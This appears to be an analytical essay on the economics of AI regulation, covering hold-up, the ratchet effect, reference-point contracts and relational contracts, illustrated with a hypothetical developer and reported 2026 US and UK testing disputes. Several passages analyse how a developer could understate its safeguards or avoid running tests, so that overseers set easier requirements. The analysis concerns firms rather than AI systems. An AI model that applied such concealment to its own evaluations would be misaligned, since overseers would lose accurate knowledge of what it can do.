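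More spending on safeguards is not always better. Regulators who allow a return on capital can encourage an electric utility to buy too much of it, and *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* uses a model to show that disallowances make this worse in some cases. AI developers could likewise pay for protection that satisfies an alarmed official but does little for the public. Anthropic's new classifier may be partly an example, since it blocks more harmless coding requests in order to stop a technique that, according to the company, gave attackers nothing new.

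### Were the June 2026 commitments a price for release?

Anthropic's four commitments to the government may be an example of hold-up. The company had already built and launched two models, and it could not sell access to Fable 5 until officials lifted the controls. According to Stanciuc, they did so once the company had made the commitments. This timing is consistent with Anthropic making the commitments in exchange for release, but it does not show that the company would have refused them on 8 June.

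Anthropic presents them as cooperation it wanted. It points to nearly two years of earlier work with the government on testing before release, and to ten weeks of close contact while officials developed the executive order. It also asked for strong regulation that would apply such rules equally to all frontier developers. Amodei apparently wanted governments to be able to block "dangerous" AI systems, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. However, Anthropic published its account on the day the government lifted the controls, when it had good reason to stay on good terms with officials.

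The individual commitments are better evidence than either side's description. Early access for government testers mostly continued an existing practice, though Anthropic expanded it and added technical staff. A common industry standard would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company probably wanted one. Reporting significant jailbreaks and showing the government its threat reports before publication are small burdens. The promise of "a significant compute allocation" and dedicated teams for shared government priorities looks most like a concession, because the government gets valuable resources and Anthropic gets little obvious benefit beyond goodwill. Anthropic did not publish the amount of compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the concession was large or token.

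Bargaining may not account for all of the nearly three weeks of talks, because officials may also have had to persuade one another. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the joint work was meant "to ensure alignment across the US Government".

Most likely, Anthropic already wanted much of this cooperation, and the restriction led it to offer more, sooner. So far, there is no sign that the experience made it spend less on safeguards. On 30 June it announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, which looks like an attempt to protect itself against another shutdown. But one company's announcement at a sensitive time is weak evidence, and other developers may have drawn a different lesson.

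### What a fixed standard leaves out

Formal work on AI regulation often assumes that the rule will hold, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* does. In the paper, a regulator announces minimum safety levels, and then the developer of a general model and the specialist that adapts it agree how to share their revenue. Safer products earn more, but each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table works through the simplest version of the paper's model for firms that share revenue equally.

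| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| General model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule backfires because the developer can stop investing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum alone. The paper proves that some weak rule has this effect however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The stronger rule doubles safety and leaves both firms better off. The firms could not achieve this with a promise, because the specialist moves last and would add only 0.25 once the developer had done its part. The paper also solves 49,686 cases in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and finds both effects again.

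The regulator in this model announces the rule and never acts again. If it could act after both firms had invested, the stronger rule would be much less attractive. By then each firm would have spent 0.25 and be waiting for revenue of 0.5, so it would accept new conditions costing almost 0.5 rather than lose that revenue. At the start, it would have refused any costing more than 0.25. Firms that expected such demands would not build the product.

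Loosening a rule later can also do harm. If the regulator drops the specialist's minimum after the developer has added 0.5, the specialist adds only 0.25. The developer then gains 0.125, less than it would have gained with no rule. A developer that invests because of a rule therefore has reason to fear both later tightening and later loosening.

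## Do developers hide good results to avoid harder requirements?

A developer can also lose by showing a regulator how well it can perform. Suppose the threshold is blocking 950 of the agency's 1,000 requests, and Halden could build a classifier that blocks 990. If the agency sees that 990 is possible, it may require 990 from then on, so Halden may prefer to show 955. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for holding back performance because good performance now brings harder targets later.

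In a ratchet, the regulator takes advantage of what it has learned about the developer, whereas in a hold-up it takes advantage of money the developer has already spent. Halden would face a ratchet even if it had recovered every dollar it put into Heron, because the agency would still know how good Halden's next classifier could be.

The idea comes from studies of Soviet planning. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that when a factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised its later targets, which gave the manager a reason to produce less. Weitzman (1980) described this way of setting targets in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* as almost universal in economic planning. The effect also occurs outside planned economies. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote a worker at a large American tyre factory, whose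 account the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. When workers in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut its piece rate. After that they took care to earn no more than $7, although they could have done much more.

### An example with two developers

Suppose safeguards come in levels on an invented scale. Each level costs Halden $1 million per model and a less able rival $2 million, but the agency cannot see these costs. It requires level 2 this year and will base each developer's requirement for next year on the level that developer shows. Customers prefer a well-protected model, so a developer that shows level 4 instead of level 2 earns an extra $3 million this year. But the agency will then require level 6 from it next year, instead of the level 3 it would require if the developer had shown level 2.

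The table gives the results in millions of dollars. In the rows marked "promise", the agency has credibly promised to require level 3 next year whatever it sees.

| Choice this year | Cost this year | Extra earnings | Cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden shows 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | −7 |
| Halden shows 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | **−5** |
| Halden shows 4, promise | 4 | 3 | 3 | **−4** |
| Rival shows 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 | −17 |
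| Rival shows 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | **−10** |
| Rival shows 4, promise | 8 | 3 | 6 | −11 |

Without the promise, Halden would lose $7 million by showing level 4 and $5 million by showing level 2, so it hides its ability and shows level 2. The rival also shows level 2, so the agency cannot tell the two apart. With the promise, Halden loses only $4 million by showing level 4, so it does. The rival still prefers level 2, because it would lose $10 million there and $11 million at level 4.

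The agency is better off with the promise, because it gets level 4 from Halden this year and level 3 next year, instead of level 2 and then level 3. Without the promise, the agency is free to demand level 6, but this doesn't help it because Halden never shows level 4. The promise is hard to believe, however, because once Halden has shown level 4, the agency would want to demand level 6.

The agency may be able to get an honest result by credibly limiting how far the requirement can rise, without freezing it. Halden will show level 4 as long as it expects next year's requirement to stay below 4. If the agency promised a requirement of 3.5, for example, Halden would lose $4.5 million, which is less than $5 million.

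Halden's choice also depends on its customers and on how much it cares about the future. If customers paid more than $5 million extra for level 4, Halden would show it even while expecting level 6. Showing level 4 leaves Halden $1 million better off this year and $3 million worse off next year, so it would also show level 4 if it gave next year less than a third of the weight of this year. A company that expects to replace its models quickly still faces the ratchet, because the agency's knowledge of the company's abilities carries over to the new models.

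### When does hiding pay?

Weitzman's factory manager knows in advance how future targets will respond to current output. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) drops this assumption because real planners seldom commit to a procedure for revising targets. In the paper's model, a planner deals for two periods with a firm that is either more or less productive, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a bonus for each unit of output and chooses new terms after the first period. If the firm has revealed that it is the more productive type, the new terms leave it no profit beyond the minimum it needs to keep operating.

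A productive firm therefore reveals itself if imitating a less productive one would sacrifice more profit now than it would protect later, and hides if it would sacrifice less. In a range between these cases, it hides only some of the time, so a modest result leaves the planner unsure. A larger first-period bonus usually makes hiding more expensive, and where it does, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be if the two sides dealt only once. An agency cannot pay Halden a bonus, but it could reward a strong result in other ways, such as a faster review.

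The planner can also set the first terms so that only a productive firm would choose to operate. That firm can then hide its productivity only by producing nothing. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best strategy even when the planner would have kept both types of firm operating in a one-off relationship. In the example above, a requirement of level 4 from the start might reveal Halden's ability, but it might also drive the rival out of the market. A regulator that wants small developers to survive would therefore find this a poor way to learn about large ones.

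In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, published in *Econometrica* in 1988), Laffont and Tirole proved that when a regulated firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range, no payment scheme in the first period leads every type of firm to reveal itself. A firm that behaves as if it were very slightly less efficient gives up almost nothing now but gets noticeably easier terms later. For example, if understating its ability by x costs a developer x² million dollars this year and saves it x million next year, understating by 0.1 costs $10,000 and saves $100,000. An agency is therefore more likely to face modest understatement than elaborate deception.

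In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could commit itself would offer the same terms in both periods, and the firm would have no reason to hide good results. They assume the regulator cannot commit, partly because one administration cannot bind the next. Freixas and colleagues add that a planner who expects new information would have to specify in advance how the terms will respond to it, which makes commitment much harder. This is especially hard in AI, where a regulator expects to learn about new attacks every month.

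Laffont and Tirole also point to a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which a manager has the opposite incentive, to appear as able as possible, because a competitive market pays according to past performance. AI developers face both incentives, since customers and investors reward them for looking capable and careful, while officials may respond by raising their requirements.

### What people do in experiments

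Much of the direct evidence for the ratchet effect comes from laboratory experiments, because researchers can rarely see how much somebody in a real company could have achieved, but can set this themselves in an experiment.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a game between firms and planners; the managers had experience of such dealings at work. Some participants played for five times the usual stakes, and only some of the instructions mentioned planners and managers. In every version, participants moved towards hiding, but slowly and incompletely. Higher stakes led to more strategic play at the start. Realistic instructions made the managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students, which suggests that people with practical experience recognise the problem more readily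 when it is described in familiar terms.

According to Charness and colleagues, most participants in an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri revealed their ability even though the other side could use that information against them, and the other side often didn't. Charness and colleagues suspected that the game had been too complicated, so they designed a simpler one.

Their 159 participants were mostly students from French engineering and business schools. A "firm" rents a food stand on campus to a "worker", who keeps what the stand earns after paying the rent. One worker in three is able, and the firm doesn't know which. In the first stage, an able worker earns 35 points by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. The firm sees the output and then sets the rent for a second stage, which lasts twice as long. An able worker then earns 70 points if the rent is low and 34 if it is high. An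 able worker therefore earns 69 points in total by revealing ability if the firm then sets a high rent, and 92.5 by hiding it if the firm sets a low one.

The participants played 20 rounds with changing partners, and a computer played the less able workers. In one version, each worker dealt with a single firm throughout the round. In another, two firms competed for each worker, and in a third, two workers competed for each firm.

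| Version | Able workers who produced a lot in stage 1 | Firms that then set a high rent |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, one worker | 106 of 280 (38%) | 98 of 106 (92%) |
| Two firms per worker | 180 of 180 (100%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Two workers per firm | 145 of 164 (88%) | 136 of 145 (94%) |

Able workers in the first version understood that high output paid better in the short run, because they chose it 93 per cent of the time in practice rounds that had no second stage. They held back once the firm could use the information their output revealed, which firms almost always did.

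Competition nearly removed the effect in both versions. When two firms wanted the same worker, a firm that raised the rent lost the worker to the other firm in 51 of 54 cases. When two workers wanted the same firm, they had less to gain from hiding because a worker who hid could not be sure of getting the stand again.

These percentages come from small samples, with only 14 able workers in the first row. Four of them always produced a lot and apparently missed the point of the game, one chose almost at random, and the other nine rarely produced a lot. An AI company with lawyers and policy staff would presumably behave more like the nine.

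The first version is also the closest to Halden's position. Competition in the experiment lets one or both sides choose their partners, but Halden cannot choose a different American regulator. It could at most release its models in another country first. Developers that compete with each other under the same regulator are in a different position, for which there is evidence from consumer electronics.

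### Standards that follow the best product

Some regulators openly set tomorrow's standard by today's best product. Japan has done this for energy efficiency since 1998, in a programme that began with nine types of product and now covers 23, according to the International Energy Agency's *Top Runner Programme*. The regulator picks the most efficient product on sale in a base year, and in a later target year every manufacturer must match it. (Formally, each manufacturer's sales have to match it on average, but television makers treated it as a minimum for every model.)

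A manufacturer that launches an unusually efficient television before the regulator chooses the standard will therefore have to meet a stricter one later. *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models two firms under such a rule and finds that both initially sell less efficient products than they otherwise would.

The data on televisions fit this prediction. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano, 2016) covers 854 models on sale in Japan between April 2008 and March 2012. The efficiency of the best new models jumped around February 2009, when the regulator settled the standard and a better television could no longer raise it. Enforcement began only in April 2012, so the makers were not simply rushing to meet a deadline.

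The jump might still have had another cause, such as a sudden fall in the cost of efficient screens. In a later version of the study, *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, Amano and Ohashi (2018) estimated the makers' costs, simulated what they would have sold under other rules, and concluded that holding back was common. Their conclusion depends on how well their model describes the makers' costs and expectations, but together with the timing of the jump it is fairly strong evidence that makers held back. It also shows that competition between producers does not always prevent the ratchet effect. Six manufacturers sold about 97 per cent of the televisions, and they competed hard enough for prices to fall steeply.

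The study suggests that such a rule can look more successful than it is. New televisions in 2011 used about half as much energy as those in 2008, but manufacturers may have had part of that improvement ready earlier and delayed it because of the rule.

American carmakers had a similar incentive in the 1970s. According to Amano and Ohashi, who draw on earlier work by White and Yao, the carmakers insisted that they could not meet the emission limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines. Two months later, a major manufacturer announced that it would be able to meet the limits. It presumably had the technology before the extension, since two months is a short time for a breakthrough, though one is possible. Selling a car that met the limits would have undermined the carmakers' case for more time.

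A firm may also reveal a better method because it wants the regulator to impose it on everyone. This pays if the method would cost the firm's rivals much more than it costs the firm. In the example of the two developers, suppose the agency applies level 6 to both as soon as Halden shows level 4. Revealing then costs Halden $2 million more than hiding, but it also raises the rival's costs next year by $6 million. Halden will reveal its ability if it gains more than a third of that $6 million as extra profit, perhaps because the rival has to raise its prices.

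The regulator then gets an honest result, but the standard may suit one company better than the public. OpenAI's support for compulsory testing raised a similar suspicion. Amano expected some television makers to push the standard up where their costs differed widely, and saw signs of this in the sales figures. In the later simulations, however, no maker had a reason to do so, even where costs differed. Similar firms have more to gain by keeping the standard low together, so developers with similar methods and costs are more likely to hide good results than to reveal them.

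### What could an AI developer hold back?

Halden could show the agency a weaker safeguard than it can build, either by keeping a stricter version of its classifier in the laboratory or by never developing one. The agency tests only the classifier it receives, so it cannot tell from a result of 955 whether Halden tried its hardest or stopped early. The public loses little if Halden runs the better classifier and understates its score, but attackers benefit if Halden leaves the better classifier switched off.

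Halden could also test less. Heron's threshold counts single requests, so Halden might avoid finding out how the classifier handles an attack spread over twenty messages. It would then have no result that could prompt the agency to add such a test, and it could truthfully say that it did not know. This is probably the most harmful form of holding back, because the people who could repair the weakness don't know about it.

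If a high score on a dangerous-capability test triggers a duty under an existing rule, a developer that conceals the score is evading that rule, and developers have their own reasons to judge that a model is below a threshold. The ratchet effect applies when officials use today's scores to set future thresholds. For example, the director of the NSA may well look at recent results when setting the threshold for covered models under Executive Order 14409. But capability attracts customers, so companies have a strong reason to publish impressive scores, at least in areas that do not alarm anyone.

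A developer under pressure may reveal much of what it can do. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks, which showed officials how quickly a leading developer can work, and they may expect the same speed next time. But the model was off the market, so the immediate benefit of a good result was far larger than any later disadvantage.

Outside testers make it harder for a developer to hide what a model can do, especially if they receive the model without its safeguards, as CAISI often does. They learn less about what the developer could have built instead and what it would have cost, which is the information the firm conceals in the economic models. Evaluators who can talk to a company's engineers, as OpenAI's new agreements allow in some cases, are more likely to learn about a stronger safeguard that the company decided not to use.

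Rivals' results can also show the agency what is possible. If another developer publishes a result of 990, Halden gains little by staying at 955. But this works only if at least one developer doesn't hold back. The companies that signed the White House accord meet regularly, which is useful but also gives them an opportunity to agree on modest standards. The US Department of Justice once accused carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Nothing public suggests that AI developers have done the same.

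Publicity also discourages developers from hiding good results. A company that advertises its safeguards can win cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, and a company that left a better safeguard unused would look very bad after a serious attack. Both give developers a reason to show good results, but only if outsiders can understand and compare them. This incentive is weaker when the framework and test reports are unpublished.

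These experiments and product studies did not involve AI developers, so the ratchet effect is only a prediction for AI. The United States has no published passing score, let alone a formula for raising one, so developers there can only guess how officials will respond to a strong result. Judging by the television case, a sign of hidden results would be a sudden improvement soon after a standard becomes final and well before anyone has to meet it. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, may offer an early chance to check. One jump would prove little, since AI safeguards change quickly anyway, but the same pattern at several companies and after several standards would be hard to explain any other way.

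## Why can a permitted tightening still cost the regulator cooperation?

A developer that hides good results is trying to avoid harder terms later, but it may also hold back because it feels badly treated, even when the agency was entitled to tighten the terms. Suppose the agency raises Heron's threshold under a clause that allows this. Halden can keep every term and still become much less helpful, for example by filing its monthly report on time but leaving out anything the form does not require. Economists have explained such behaviour partly by resentment and partly by calculation, since a developer has less reason to help once it doubts that the agency will help in return.

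### What people feel entitled to

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) distinguish between keeping to the letter of an agreement (perfunctory performance) and keeping to its spirit (consummate performance). A court can enforce only the first. For example, a judge can find out whether a wedding caterer delivered the food, but not whether she took care over the cake. Taking care requires little extra effort, so she does it gladly if she feels well treated. But if she feels she got less than she was due, she does only what she must, which Hart and Moore call shading.

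In their theory, the agreement determines what each side feels entitled to. If it permits only one outcome, neither side feels cheated. If it permits several, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best, so somebody will be disappointed. When the actual outcome falls short of a side's best permitted outcome by an amount a, that side shades until the other side has lost θa, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how willing and able people are to retaliate.

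For example, suppose a buyer values a product at 100 and the seller can make it for nothing. If they leave the price open and later settle on 60, the buyer is disappointed by 60 and the seller by 40, so they lose 100θ between them. They would lose the same total at any other price, because changing the price only shifts disappointment from one side to the other. If they fix the price at the start, they have nothing to argue about later and avoid this loss.

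The same reasoning applies to Heron. In the first example, raising the threshold from 950 to 990 after release cost Halden $30 million and saved the public $35 million, a net gain of $5 million. Suppose the agreement had allowed the agency to choose any threshold from 950 to 990. Halden would feel entitled to 950 and resent losing $30 million at 990. If θ is 0.1, its shading costs the agency $3 million, and raising the threshold is still worthwhile. If θ is 0.5, the shading costs $15 million, and society ends up $10 million worse off than with a fixed threshold of 950. The break-even point is θ = 1/6. Staying at 950 under the flexible agreement would also cause resentment, because officials would feel entitled to the $35 million of protection they had given up, and they might then answer Halden's questions slowly.

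Flexibility is still useful when circumstances change. Hart and Moore give an example in which a price fixed at 9 prevents a sale if the seller's cost turns out to be 10, and a price fixed at 10 prevents one if the product turns out to be worth only 9 to the buyer. A range from 9 to 10 always allows a sale, and at worst the buyer and seller argue over a difference of 1. An agency that can imagine needing 965 would therefore do better to reserve the right to go to 965 than to 990.

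Hart and Moore's basic model covers only outcomes, but they add that people may accept an unwelcome choice if the other side had the agreed right to make it and the choice seems reasonable, though persuading them of this takes effort. The Commerce Department made no such effort when it restricted Fable 5 by letter without giving reasons. In its statement that evening, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". So the company objected only to how the government had used its power. A company in a dispute would probably say this anyway, but the statement suggests that a regulator can prevent resentment with little effort by giving reasons.

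### The experiment

Hart and Moore admitted that no existing experiment supported exactly what they assumed. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) therefore tested the theory in a paper with the same main title, *Contracts as Reference Points*. Their subjects were 328 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics or psychology. Half were buyers and half were sellers. They played 15 rounds in groups of two buyers and two sellers, and the groups changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Each buyer wanted one unit of a product and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete.

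1. The buyer chooses a type of contract. A rigid contract fixes the price now. A flexible contract fixes only the lowest price, and the buyer later picks any price from there up to 140.
2. The two sellers compete for the contract in an auction. The price starts at 35 points and rises until one of them accepts.
3. A computer draws the seller's cost, which is 20 with a probability of 80 per cent and 80 otherwise. At the high cost, a rigid contract leads to no sale, and each side receives 10 points.
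4. If there is a sale under a flexible contract, the buyer picks the price.
5. The seller delivers normal or low quality. Low quality costs the seller 5 points more and lowers the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100.

The researchers measured shading by whether sellers chose low quality. Choosing it lost the seller 5 points and reduced the buyer's earnings by 40, so nobody interested only in money would do it. If all the players cared only about money, prices would fall to 35 and a buyer would earn an average of 93 points a round with a flexible contract and 86 with a rigid one, so every buyer would choose the flexible contract.

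The students behaved differently. Competition pushed the auction prices down to an average of about 40 under both contracts. But when the cost was low, buyers with flexible contracts paid more than the minimum 75 per cent of the time, and the average price was 51. Their sellers still shaded considerably, while sellers with rigid contracts hardly ever did. Buyers earned more with rigid contracts, even though these ruled out a sale whenever the cost was high, and a substantial share of buyers chose them. Flexibility was worth 7 points a round, but the higher prices alone outweighed that, because paying 11 points more in four rounds out of five cost buyers almost 9 points a round.

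A simple dislike of unequal shares does not easily explain this result, because sellers with rigid contracts complained less even though they received less. Fehr and colleagues conclude that people accept harsh terms that result from fair competition, and feel aggrieved mainly about choices made within the contract.

Two variations of the experiment support this. Sellers shaded less when the highest price under a flexible contract was 95 instead of 140. They shaded significantly even under rigid contracts when a random draw set the same prices that the auctions had produced.

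The random draw matters most for AI, because regulators don't compete to set Heron's threshold. If the agency simply announces 950, Halden may resent the number even if it never changes. Hart and Moore suggest that people also compare their terms with what others in the market receive, so Halden would probably resent 950 less if its rivals had to meet it too. Anthropic made this comparison in its June statement, arguing that applying the Fable 5 standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

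The players were strangers who earned an average of 59 Swiss francs for two hours and could not talk things over. The same researchers, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, acknowledged in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011) that earlier experiments had left out informal agreements. This is a serious gap here because most of what developers and officials expect from each other is informal.

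### Do companies shade?

When a company seems aggrieved, the feelings are those of the people who work for it. Hart and Moore cite studies of employees and contractors who responded to bad treatment with poor work, negligence or sabotage. One of these studies, by the economist Alexandre Mas, found that police officers in New Jersey made fewer arrests after arbitrators had rejected their pay demands. These workers were angry with their own employer, so the evidence does not apply directly to a company that is angry with a regulator. *Global Sourcing if Contracts are Reference Points* (2023) applies the theory to dealings between firms, but it assumes that decision-makers shade without testing whether they do.

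Shading by a company is most plausible in small matters that managers leave to their staff. Halden's board will decide on commercial grounds whether to give the agency computing power worth millions, but an engineer decides for herself whether to call the agency about something odd she noticed, and a grudge may be enough to stop her. However, engineers who care about safety may go on helping the government's testers whatever they think of the officials who restricted their model.

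Much of the help an agency needs is of this small kind. The agency can write the items in the table's middle column into an agreement, but it depends on Halden's goodwill for those in the last column.

| Help | What the agency can require | What it can hardly require |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | The finished model two weeks before release | An unfinished version, while changes are still cheap |
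| Staff time | Two engineers during the tests | The two who know the classifier best |
| Reporting | A notice of every serious misuse | A hunch that a harmless pattern may become serious |

A law could move some of this help into the middle column, for instance by setting an earlier date for access, but it could not easily compel candour, because an inspector cannot prove that an engineer withheld a hunch.

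### Promises that depend on future dealings

A developer may also stop volunteering information out of calculation rather than resentment, because an agency that has broken one understanding will probably break the next. A relational contract is an understanding that the parties keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court enforces it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed such contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), and Jonathan Levin worked out which ones serve the parties best in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003).

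Suppose the agency has given Halden to understand that it will leave the threshold at 950 unless a new danger appears. If it tightens anyway, it gains G once. In every later round, it then loses voluntary help worth C, where a round might be one model release. Let δ be the weight that the agency gives to the next round compared with the present one. The lost help is worth δC + δ²C + δ³C and so on, which adds up to δC/(1−δ). The agency therefore keeps its word if

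G ≤ δC/(1−δ).

With C = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 90, so the agency would turn down a gain of up to nine times the value of one round's help. Now suppose there is also a 40 per cent chance each round that the office changes hands and the understanding lapses. The help then continues into the next round with a probability of only 0.6, so δ falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the limit falls to about 12.

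| Chance of a lapse each round | Effective δ | Largest gain the agency will turn down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 43 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 26 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 12 |

Even a 10 per cent chance of a lapse cuts the limit by more than half. The officials in the last row are as honest as those in the first, but they have less to lose by breaking their word, because the help may stop soon whatever they do. Halden can work this out too, and will trust them less from the start.

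The agency has more to lose if other developers are watching. If it has the same understanding with five developers, and all five would withdraw their help after one breach, C is 50 and the limit is about 59, even with a 40 per cent chance of a lapse. But the other four have to know about the breach. If the terms and the evidence are secret, only Halden reacts, and the limit goes back to 12.

In Levin's model, the two sides can pay each other, so an informal agreement can survive as long as the relationship is worth more than their combined temptation to break the agreement. An agency cannot pay Halden for its patience, so each side needs its own reason to keep cooperating. Levin also showed that when one side judges performance privately, the best arrangement ends the relationship after poor performance. This suggests a problem for an agency with classified evidence. If Halden always believed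 the agency's claim to have found a new danger, the agency could tighten the threshold whenever it liked. Halden therefore has to respond to some claims by withdrawing help, and will occasionally do so when the claim was true.

### The turnover at CAISI

CAISI had three people in charge between April and November 2026. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. If a round lasts three or four months, a 40 per cent chance of a new head each round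 is not too high an estimate.

An understanding can survive a new head, though. The centre's testers kept evaluating models through the first of these changes, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of president, although they had to be renegotiated. The example in which every change ends the understanding is therefore too pessimistic for CAISI, but a developer can no longer assume that the person who gave it an assurance will still be in the job when it matters.

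The halt to the centre's publications also weakens its promises. In June officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. They also had it take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It was still not publishing in November. If developers can't see how the centre treats others, they have no way to respond when it treats one of them badly. In the example, this accounts for the difference between a limit of 59 and a limit of 12.

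It is also unclear who makes the promises. In June the centre's testers depended on Anthropic's help, while other officials in the same department restricted Fable 5. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that the temptation to break an understanding depends on who has the right to decide. The officials with that right would not have borne most of the loss if Anthropic's engineers had stopped answering the testers' questions, so they had less reason to avoid restricting the model.

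A closer connection between the centre and the White House might reduce this problem. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there, under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the people who can decide on a tightening also heard from the testers how it would harm cooperation, they would at least weigh that harm in their decision.

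The arrangement has two drawbacks. First, White House staff also change often. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led AI policy there, both stepped down in 2026. Second, critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings for political reasons. A developer that shares this fear has reason to be less candid, since it cannot tell who will read its list of weaknesses or why. Supporters of the change reply that the centre could gain influence and money. It has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A centre that small depends heavily on developers' engineers, so losing their goodwill would hurt it more than a larger one.

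The next change may come from Congress. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for clients after Democrats won both chambers in November, the law firm WilmerHale expects legislators to ask how the centre's mission, staff and independence have changed. Their questions might bring back publication, which would help, but could also lead to another reorganisation.

### The dispute over British testing

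Under an understanding with UK AISI, American developers regularly let it test models before release, although no law required them to. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard.

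The request forced the companies to choose between letting down the institute and annoying the White House, according to the Greek outlet Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the company's second such refusal within a month. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

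The two cases are compatible with a rule that the Americans test first and the British second. Mythos 5.1 may also have been a special case, because Anthropic had released it only to some US organisations and said it was working with the government to extend access to international partners. Even so, the institute can lose much of its influence by testing second. If Halden plans to release Heron in 30 days and American testers take 25 of them, the British have five days to find a flaw and persuade Halden to fix it.

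On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had immediately replied to questions, according to Reuters' summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, the restriction lasted a few weeks after it became public.

The British institute had not tightened any terms or broken any promise, yet it lost access to at least one model. A fall in cooperation therefore does not prove that a regulator has treated a developer badly. For the institute, a veto from Washington works like a change of office in the formula, because it can end an understanding that both parties want to keep. The reversal restored access, but developers and British officials now know that another request could come with the next model. American officials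 could also lose from this, since British testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5.

### Did cooperation fall after June 2026?

If the theories are right and officials treated Anthropic unfairly, the company should have become less helpful after the restriction, and other developers might have become more careful. Nothing in the public record shows a general withdrawal from cooperation. In its June commitments, Anthropic offered government testers more help than before. Before the controls ended, an administration source told Axios that Anthropic had "worked positively with the government". OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. The Associated Press' account of CAISI's troubles mentions no developer that has left the agency's testing.

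Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI at the beginning of June, before the restriction, so that call is not evidence of how the company reacted to the restriction. The accord does not commit anyone to help government testers, and its outside auditors may even replace them. In the Associated Press' report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing still plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A company can limit what such evaluators see, or end their contract. A developer that had lost patience with officials might well prefer evaluators it hires itself, but so might one that was only doing what the accord requires.

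There are also a few signs of caution. WilmerHale advised AI companies in November to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". Its stated reason was that these must be consistent with what a company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and it did not mention Fable 5, so the advice is poor evidence of a reaction to the June restriction. But it does point to another risk of being candid. The firm expects the new majorities in Congress to use document requests and subpoenas, and tells companies to review their past dealings with the government. An engineer's frank email to CAISI about a weak safeguard could then end up in a public hearing, even if CAISI behaves fairly.

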